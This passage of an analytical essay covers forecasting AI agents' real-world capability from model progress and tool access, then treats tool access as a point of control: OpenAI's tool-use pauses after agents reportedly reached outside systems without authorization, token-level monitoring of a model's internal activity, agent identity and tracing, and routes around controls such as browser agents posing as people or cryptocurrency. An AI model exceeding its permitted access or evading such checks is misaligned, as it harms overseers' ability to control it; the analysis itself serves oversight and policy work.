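METR's curve gives rough dates for the example. METR puts the average slope at about 0.6, so each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. Two doublings would raise an 80% success rate to 93% and a 40% rate to 69%, close to the better model's rates in the example. At four months per doubling, that would take eight months. Processing invoices differs from METR's software tasks, so the following dates only illustrate the pattern.

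The table extends the example to two years. In the third column, access stays the same throughout. In the fourth, a major accounting vendor opens its service after a year, and the share of connected firms rises from 20% to 60%. In the last, the vendor instead blocks automated browsers after a year, and the share of unconnected firms with a permitted browser route falls from 50% to 10%.

| Month | Success with connectors / in browser | Access unchanged | Vendor opens | Vendor blocks browsers |
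|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% / 40% | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| 8 | 93% / 69% | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| 16 | 98% / 88% | 55% | 76% | 27% |
| 24 | 99% / 96% | 58% | 79% | 28% |

A forecast based only on model trends overestimates progress when access lags behind. By month 16, the model succeeds 98% of the time on a benchmark that supplies the connectors, but agents complete only 55% of the jobs. Extending the trend in the real completion rate helps, but only for a while. A forecaster who saw that rate rise by 14 points in eight months would predict 60% by month 16 and 74% by month 24. If access doesn't change, the completion rate can't exceed 60%, because agents have no permitted route in the other 40% of firms. Its growth therefore slows even though the model's horizon keeps doubling at the same rate.

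The same forecast underestimates progress when access opens suddenly. Someone who modelled the improvement in success rates perfectly but assumed access would stay the same would predict 55% for month 16. If the vendor had opened its service, the true figure would be 76%. No benchmark would have revealed the difference in advance, because it came from the vendor's decision rather than the model.

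Blocking can reduce deployed capability while models improve. In the last column, agents complete fewer jobs in month 24 than at the start, even though they are much better at the work.

To forecast many jobs at once, a forecaster can calculate *D* for each job on a fixed list and average the results, with constant weights based on how often people do each job.

### Objections to a joint forecast

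A model-only forecast relies on published scores, while the joint forecast needs values for *s* and *g* that hardly anybody collects. Surveys usually record whether a firm uses agents, but rarely whether an agent can reach every system a particular job requires. A forecaster who guesses *s* and *g* could get a worse answer than one who ignores them.

Wide ranges can still be informative. If *s* is between 0.1 and 0.4 and *g* is between 0.3 and 0.7, the starting success rates give a total between 19% and 49%. This forecast is very uncertain, but it rules out the 80% that a benchmark would suggest. The inputs can also be measured in principle. A random sample of 100 firms would usually estimate *s* to within about 8 percentage points, and an error of that size would shift the total by about 5 points.

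Selection is harder to deal with. The first firms to connect their agents probably have the tidiest data, so a success rate measured there may not carry over to firms that connect later. If the newly connected firms in the example have a success rate of 60% instead of 80%, more connectors raise the total to only 48%, not 56%. Forecasters should measure *m₁* separately for recently connected firms.

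The formula is less prone to double counting than a forecast that adds separate gains. The better model may have written some of the new connectors, but the formula uses only the final values of the four inputs, so the result is still 68%.

Critics could go further and argue that the growth of tools follows model progress. Eloundou and colleagues similarly suggested that models past a certain level would help build the software that makes them more useful. If connectors reliably arrived six months after the models that could use them, a forecaster could relate the completion rate directly to past model scores. That forecast would be simpler than a joint one and just as accurate.

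A close historical correlation wouldn't prove this, since any two things that grew quickly after 2024 will appear related. The useful evidence comes from periods when one changed and the other didn't. Amazon's block on Muse, for example, removed access one evening though the model hadn't changed.

The case for forecasting from model trends alone is stronger for broad averages than for single jobs. If thousands of vendors each decide whether to let agents use their tools, decisions to allow and to block access will partly cancel out, and the average may follow model progress fairly smoothly. Where a few companies control most of a market, one company's decision can shift the average. A model-only forecast could therefore be adequate for office work as a whole but badly wrong about a single job such as processing invoices.

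### A back-test that could decide between the forecasts

A back-test checks a forecasting method by hiding later data from it and comparing its predictions with what happened. Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, then fitted it to the first three and predicted the fourth. For the leading models, predicting scores directly from release dates gave a typical error of about 12.5 percentage points. Predicting a general measure of ability first, and then predicting scores from that measure, reduced the error to 8 to 10 points. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the results are weak evidence about longer forecasts.

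The same design could compare model-only and joint forecasts. Every three months, researchers would record how many jobs from a fixed list agents completed in a sample of firms, along with the routes open to them. At each date, they would use only the data available by then to make four forecasts for six and twelve months ahead:

- The completion rate stays the same.
- It follows model scores, with a delay if that fits the earlier data better.
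- It follows model scores and the number of public tools.
- It follows the formula, with separate trends for *s*, *g*, *m₁* and *m₂*.

The researchers should test the formula first with the actual values of *s* and *g*, to see whether it describes deployed capability correctly, and then with values predicted in advance, to see whether it is useful for forecasting. It could easily pass the first test and fail the second, because it's hard to predict when a vendor will open its service.

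Existing records are not enough to run the whole test on the past, so the best option is to publish forecasts now and score them later. Stein dated each tool to the creation of its server, so a forecast of 2025 based on that series would count some tools before anyone had built them. There is also no matching record of completed jobs. Researchers can rerun an old model while its developer keeps it available, but they can't recreate the permissions that firms gave agents in 2025.

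A faster test would track firms that gain a connector in a given month against similar firms that don't, with both groups using the same model. The competing views predict different results. The figures below use the starting success rates for the joint forecast and an assumed 80% success rate by either route for the view that connectors don't matter.

| View | Firms that already allowed a browser | Firms with no earlier route |
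|---|---|---|
| Joint forecast | Rises from 40% to 80% | Rises from 0% to 80% |
| Connectors don't matter if agents have permission | Stays at 80% | Rises from 0% to 80% |
| Model-only forecast | No change | No change |

The comparison is more informative among firms that already allowed a browser, because nearly everyone would expect a connector to help an agent that previously had no access. If the true difference is 40 points, about two dozen firms in each group, with one independent job per firm, should be enough to detect it. Detecting a 5-point difference would take roughly a thousand firms in each group, but an effect that small would matter little to most forecasts.

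If the formula is no more accurate in the longer test than the forecast based on model scores with a delay, forecasters should drop *s* and *g* and use the simpler method. If the formula is more accurate only around large openings and blocks, they could use the model trend in ordinary months and make a separate estimate for each major vendor that might change its policy.

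## Tool access as a point of control for regulators and laboratories

Proposals to control advanced AI often focus on who may train a model, who may use it and who can obtain a copy of its weights. Agents also depend on tools, so a regulator, a bank or an AI laboratory could limit what agents do by controlling which tools they can access. How well this works depends on which part of a tool the organization controls.

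### Weights, connector code and services

A connector to a bank relies on code that turns an agent's call into a request, and on the bank's own service, which carries out the request. Anyone with a copy of the code can keep running it, and its author can't recall it, as with the weights of an open-weight model. But the bank runs the service and can refuse a request no matter what code sent it.

Withdrawing a service also limits agents that run on open-weight models. If a developer releases a model's weights and later finds that the model is good at fraud, it can't take the weights back, but banks can still require extra checks before any agent sends money. Stein similarly distinguishes between the model, which determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, and the tools, which determine whether the agent can turn that tendency into harmful actions.

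| | Closed weights | Open weights | Public connector code | Service behind a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | The developer and its cloud hosts | Anyone with a copy | Anyone with a copy | The company that runs it |
| Number of holders | Few | Unlimited | Unlimited | One per service, but many thousands of services |
| Can the holder withdraw access later? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| What the holder can observe | Prompts, outputs and tool calls | Only its own use | Only its own use | Requests and accounts, but not the agent's instructions |
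| How people avoid control | Switch to another model | No control to avoid | No control to avoid | Use another service, or let the agent pose as a person |

An AI company that keeps a model's weights closed has control over everything the model can do, but it loses that control once copies are in circulation. A bank keeps control of its service no matter which models are released, but only over its own accounts. An investigator may need records from both, because the AI company can see what a user asked for and the bank can see where the money went.

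### OpenAI's pauses on tool use

In 2026, AI agents reached outside systems without authorization, and OpenAI responded twice by restricting its own models' use of tools. That summer, it paused research-cluster runs that let frontier models execute code or use certain tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company later restored a more limited way to run code and assessed each workload before letting it resume.

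The September pause was broader. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, OpenAI paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model. OpenAI said the pause would last until it had confirmed its fix for a gap in its network controls and tested the system further with simulated attacks. It's unclear from this wording whether the pause also covered customers' agents.

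A laboratory can restrict a model's tools without withdrawing the model, which could still answer questions and draft text. It can also leave the tools on and monitor their use. From August, OpenAI monitored all tool-using inference by its Astra model, which it had not yet released. Automated classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to other systems, which examine the tool calls. If staff can't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. According to Help Net Security, the monitoring takes extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored inference uses. A bank couldn't monitor an agent this way, because it can't see the model's internal activity.

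OpenAI imposed these limits on itself, and they did not bind its competitors. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in August, the same month as OpenAI's measures, that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report. A laboratory that restricts tools when its competitors don't may lose customers to them, and its restrictions don't affect open-weight models.

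### How UK authorities monitor payment tools

Stein's count of public tools is part of a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England. The authorities want early warning of agents that move money, especially cryptocurrency, where regulators have less oversight. One concern is an "agent bank run", in which many agents that rely on the same few models might all react to bad news by withdrawing deposits at once. Stein describes such risks as mostly theoretical.

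The monitoring uses Stein's grades, assigned by a language model, for how directly each public server can move money. Combining the grades with the servers' creation dates gives a monthly count of servers at each grade. Six human labellers agreed with the model's grades on 83% of servers.

The main advantage of monitoring public tools is that it can reveal new uses of agents sooner than surveys and interviews with regulated firms. A server for a Coinbase wallet appeared on GitHub in January 2025, about three months before the official version. When Stein compared the methods, surveys and interviews had not yet picked up wallets for agents. Regulators can therefore use public tools to help decide which firms to question.

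But the method has the same gaps as Stein's other counts, which leave out tool calls, private servers and payments made through a browser. Location data cover only some downloads from one of the two package registries. In those data, about half the downloads of action tools come from the United States, which may partly reflect who uses that registry. The Bank of England therefore can't use these figures to estimate the share of British payments that agents make.

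Stein recommends the method for early scanning, followed by interviews and usage data. Regulators could monitor public registries of skills to see what people do with general-purpose tools, since a skill often describes a specific job. For finance, Stein also proposes tracking agents' share of all transactions, but banks could supply that figure only if they could tell an agent's payment from a customer's.

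### Registries and admission rules

A public registry could refuse to list dangerous or badly made servers, but the effect would depend on whether it also hosts them. Guo and colleagues distinguish directories that only list servers from those that also run them in the cloud. Removing a listing makes a server harder to find, but existing copies keep working. A company that hosts a server can switch it off.

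Admission rules seem loose in at least some directories, where Guo and colleagues found many placeholders and unaltered templates. Stricter rules would take considerable work to enforce. The official MCP registry doesn't record a server's tools, so the registry's operators couldn't apply a rule about payment tools from the listing alone. They would have to read the code or connect to the server, and then check again later, because a server's operator can add tools after admission.

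The listings are also spread across many companies and countries. Of the 17 directories that Tang and colleagues studied, the six with Chinese operators hold about 56% of the valid listings and the four with American operators hold about 22%, though many listings are duplicates. Guo and colleagues found that 42% of projects appeared in more than one directory but only 6.9% in four or more. A regulator who persuaded one directory to remove a server would often find it in another, and no directory would give the regulator a complete list.

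Rules about which tools a registry admits are better suited to improving the quality of tools than to denying agents a capability. Tang and colleagues found that when several tools do the same job, often only some of them trigger security alerts. A registry could exclude the tools that trigger alerts and still leave agents with a safer alternative. But 74% of public tools have at least 20 alternatives, so removing a capability would usually mean finding and removing more than 20 tools.

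### Identifying agents and their owners

A service can't apply separate rules to agents unless it can recognise them. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose several systems that would sit outside the agent:

- Identity binding links an agent to a person or company that can answer for it, much as a licence plate links a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and reveal it only when necessary, for example in a legal case.
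- Certification lets an auditor or another party vouch for facts about an agent, such as which tools it can access and how much it may do without approval.
- An agent ID identifies one running copy of an agent and can carry its certificates. It can also link the agent to any helper agents it creates.
- An agent channel is a separate entrance to a service. In an emergency, the service could close this channel while people continued to use the ordinary website.

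A bank could admit agents only through a channel that requires an ID, and let an agent make payments only if its certificate allows them. The bank could then count agents' payments, which Stein's method can't do.

These systems create risks of their own. Attackers could steal IDs or use them to find agents with access to valuable accounts. Certifiers may also do their job badly. Chan and colleagues cite TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies but often failed to check them. One study found that the websites TrustARC certified were less trustworthy than uncertified ones. An ID is useful only if many services recognise it.

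*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace agents without registering them all in advance. It uses "canaries", distinctive pieces of text in the material an agent reads. The company that provides the agent can then search its records for the text and find the responsible account. In tests, simple canaries worked almost perfectly when the owner wasn't trying to hide, and a version that survives paraphrasing also held up against attempts to evade it. The method needs a provider with records to search, so it presumably can't trace an open-weight model that someone runs at home. For such cases, Chan and colleagues suggest collecting incident reports from the people and services the agents deal with.

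Official standards work is at an early stage. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, in which it asks how companies should identify agents and what support exists for protocols such as MCP. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST plans to adapt existing login standards instead of inventing new ones, and to study logs that trace an agent's actions to the person who delegated the authority. Galluzzo (2026) notes in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. Such standards could help a company control its own agents, but they wouldn't by themselves require anyone to identify an agent on a public website.

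### Servers on private computers

Anyone can write or copy an MCP server and run it without telling a registry. This makes it hard to control tools that need nothing beyond the owner's computer, such as those that edit files or run code. Someone who combines these tools with an open-weight model doesn't depend on any company that could withdraw access.

The objection is much weaker for tools that depend on an outside service. A bank, for example, can refuse a payment without finding the connector that requested it.

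Employers can also find servers that registries miss. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) explains that local servers run with the user's permissions and leave traces on the machine, including running processes and configuration files. The detector tested in the paper reads only the configuration files in the user's profile, so it misses servers set up inside projects. This monitoring works on computers that an employer manages, but it doesn't help a regulator find servers on private computers.

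### Agents that use a browser

An agent with a browser doesn't need a registry, and a service may mistake it for the customer whose login it uses. Strict rules for connectors could make agents harder to supervise if people responded by giving them a browser and a password instead of a connector with limited rights.

Chan and colleagues suggest making separate channels for agents more attractive than ordinary web pages, for example by allowing more requests per minute. When they wrote in early 2025, agents had an incentive to use such channels because they had difficulty with websites designed for people, but Chan and colleagues warned that this incentive might not last. For short tasks in business software, it seems to have disappeared already, since Bechard and colleagues found that agents did about as well in a browser as from a command line. Lower cost and faster responses could still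 draw agents to a separate channel, but an owner who wants to hide an agent would have little reason to use one.

A service can avoid part of this problem by checking the action instead of how the request arrived. A bank could require the account holder to confirm every large transfer on a separate device, whether the request came from a person, a connector or a browser agent. Stein suggests that developers and regulators could require human authentication for consequential actions such as large transfers and legal registrations. The check would fail if the agent also controlled the confirmation device, or if the customer approved requests without reading them. It would also be impractical for ordinary browsing, because users would have to confirm every page or message.

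### Power over who may use agents

If control over tools works, it gives power to whoever exercises it. A few companies that run app directories, process payments or provide cloud hosting could decide which agents can do useful work. They might favour their own products, a concern already raised in the disputes over WhatsApp and Amazon. A government could press the same companies to cut off lawful activities it dislikes. Chan and colleagues also warn that linking actions to identities can discourage whistleblowers and put people at risk if their details leak.

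Regulators could reduce these dangers by limiting what a gatekeeper may decide. They could require a payment company to admit any agent that meets published conditions, explain each refusal, and allow an appeal. Emergency blocks could expire unless a court or regulator renewed them. However, these protections slow the process, which gives a harmful agent more time to act.

The power to control agents' access also depends on where the check takes place. A bank that vets agents for its own accounts has less power than an app directory that decides which agents can reach thousands of services. Spreading decisions across services makes abuse less damaging, but it also produces uneven rules and lets agents look for services with the weakest checks. Platforms can already exclude agents through their terms, so leaving tools unregulated wouldn't remove private power.

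### Where control could work best

Control should work best where few organisations can carry out an action, they know their customers, and they can delay or reverse it. It should work worst where agents have many substitutes. Judged by these conditions, the sectors rank roughly as follows:

| Sector | Who can refuse the agent | Main way around the control | Likely strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank and card payments | Banks, card networks and payment companies | Cryptocurrency | Strong |
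| Remotely operated laboratories | Laboratory operators | A less careful operator, or private equipment | Strong |
| Business software | Vendors and employers | A browser with an employee's login | Moderate |
| Cryptocurrency | Exchanges and hosted wallet services | A wallet the owner controls directly | Weak to moderate |
| General web access | Individual websites | Another site, or an agent that poses as a person | Weak |
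| Local files and code | The computer's owner | None needed | Very weak |

Banks already have to identify their customers, and US law lets consumers dispute fraudulent card payments, so some mistakes can be corrected afterwards. Physical harm from a laboratory experiment may be impossible to undo, so the operator has to review an order before the equipment runs. This is feasible because the operator controls the machines and materials each experiment uses. The high ranking for laboratories is less certain than the one for payments because there is little evidence of how agents use laboratories.

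A simple formula gives a rough estimate of how many forbidden actions a rule would stop:

*share stopped = c × b × (1 − m)*

Here *c* is the share of forbidden actions attempted through services the rule covers, *b* is the share of those attempts that the services block, and *m* is the share of blocked actions that people complete elsewhere. If a payment rule covers 80% of attempts, services block 90% of those, and half of the blocked payments move to cryptocurrency, the rule stops 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 36%, of forbidden payments. If a website rule covers 30% of attempts, sites block half of those, and 80% of the blocked actions move to other sites, the rule stops only 3%.

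These values are assumptions, but they show why a high blocking rate at one bank or website can overstate a rule's effect. A forecaster also has to count the legitimate work the rule prevents, such as payments that agents could otherwise have made without a person's approval.
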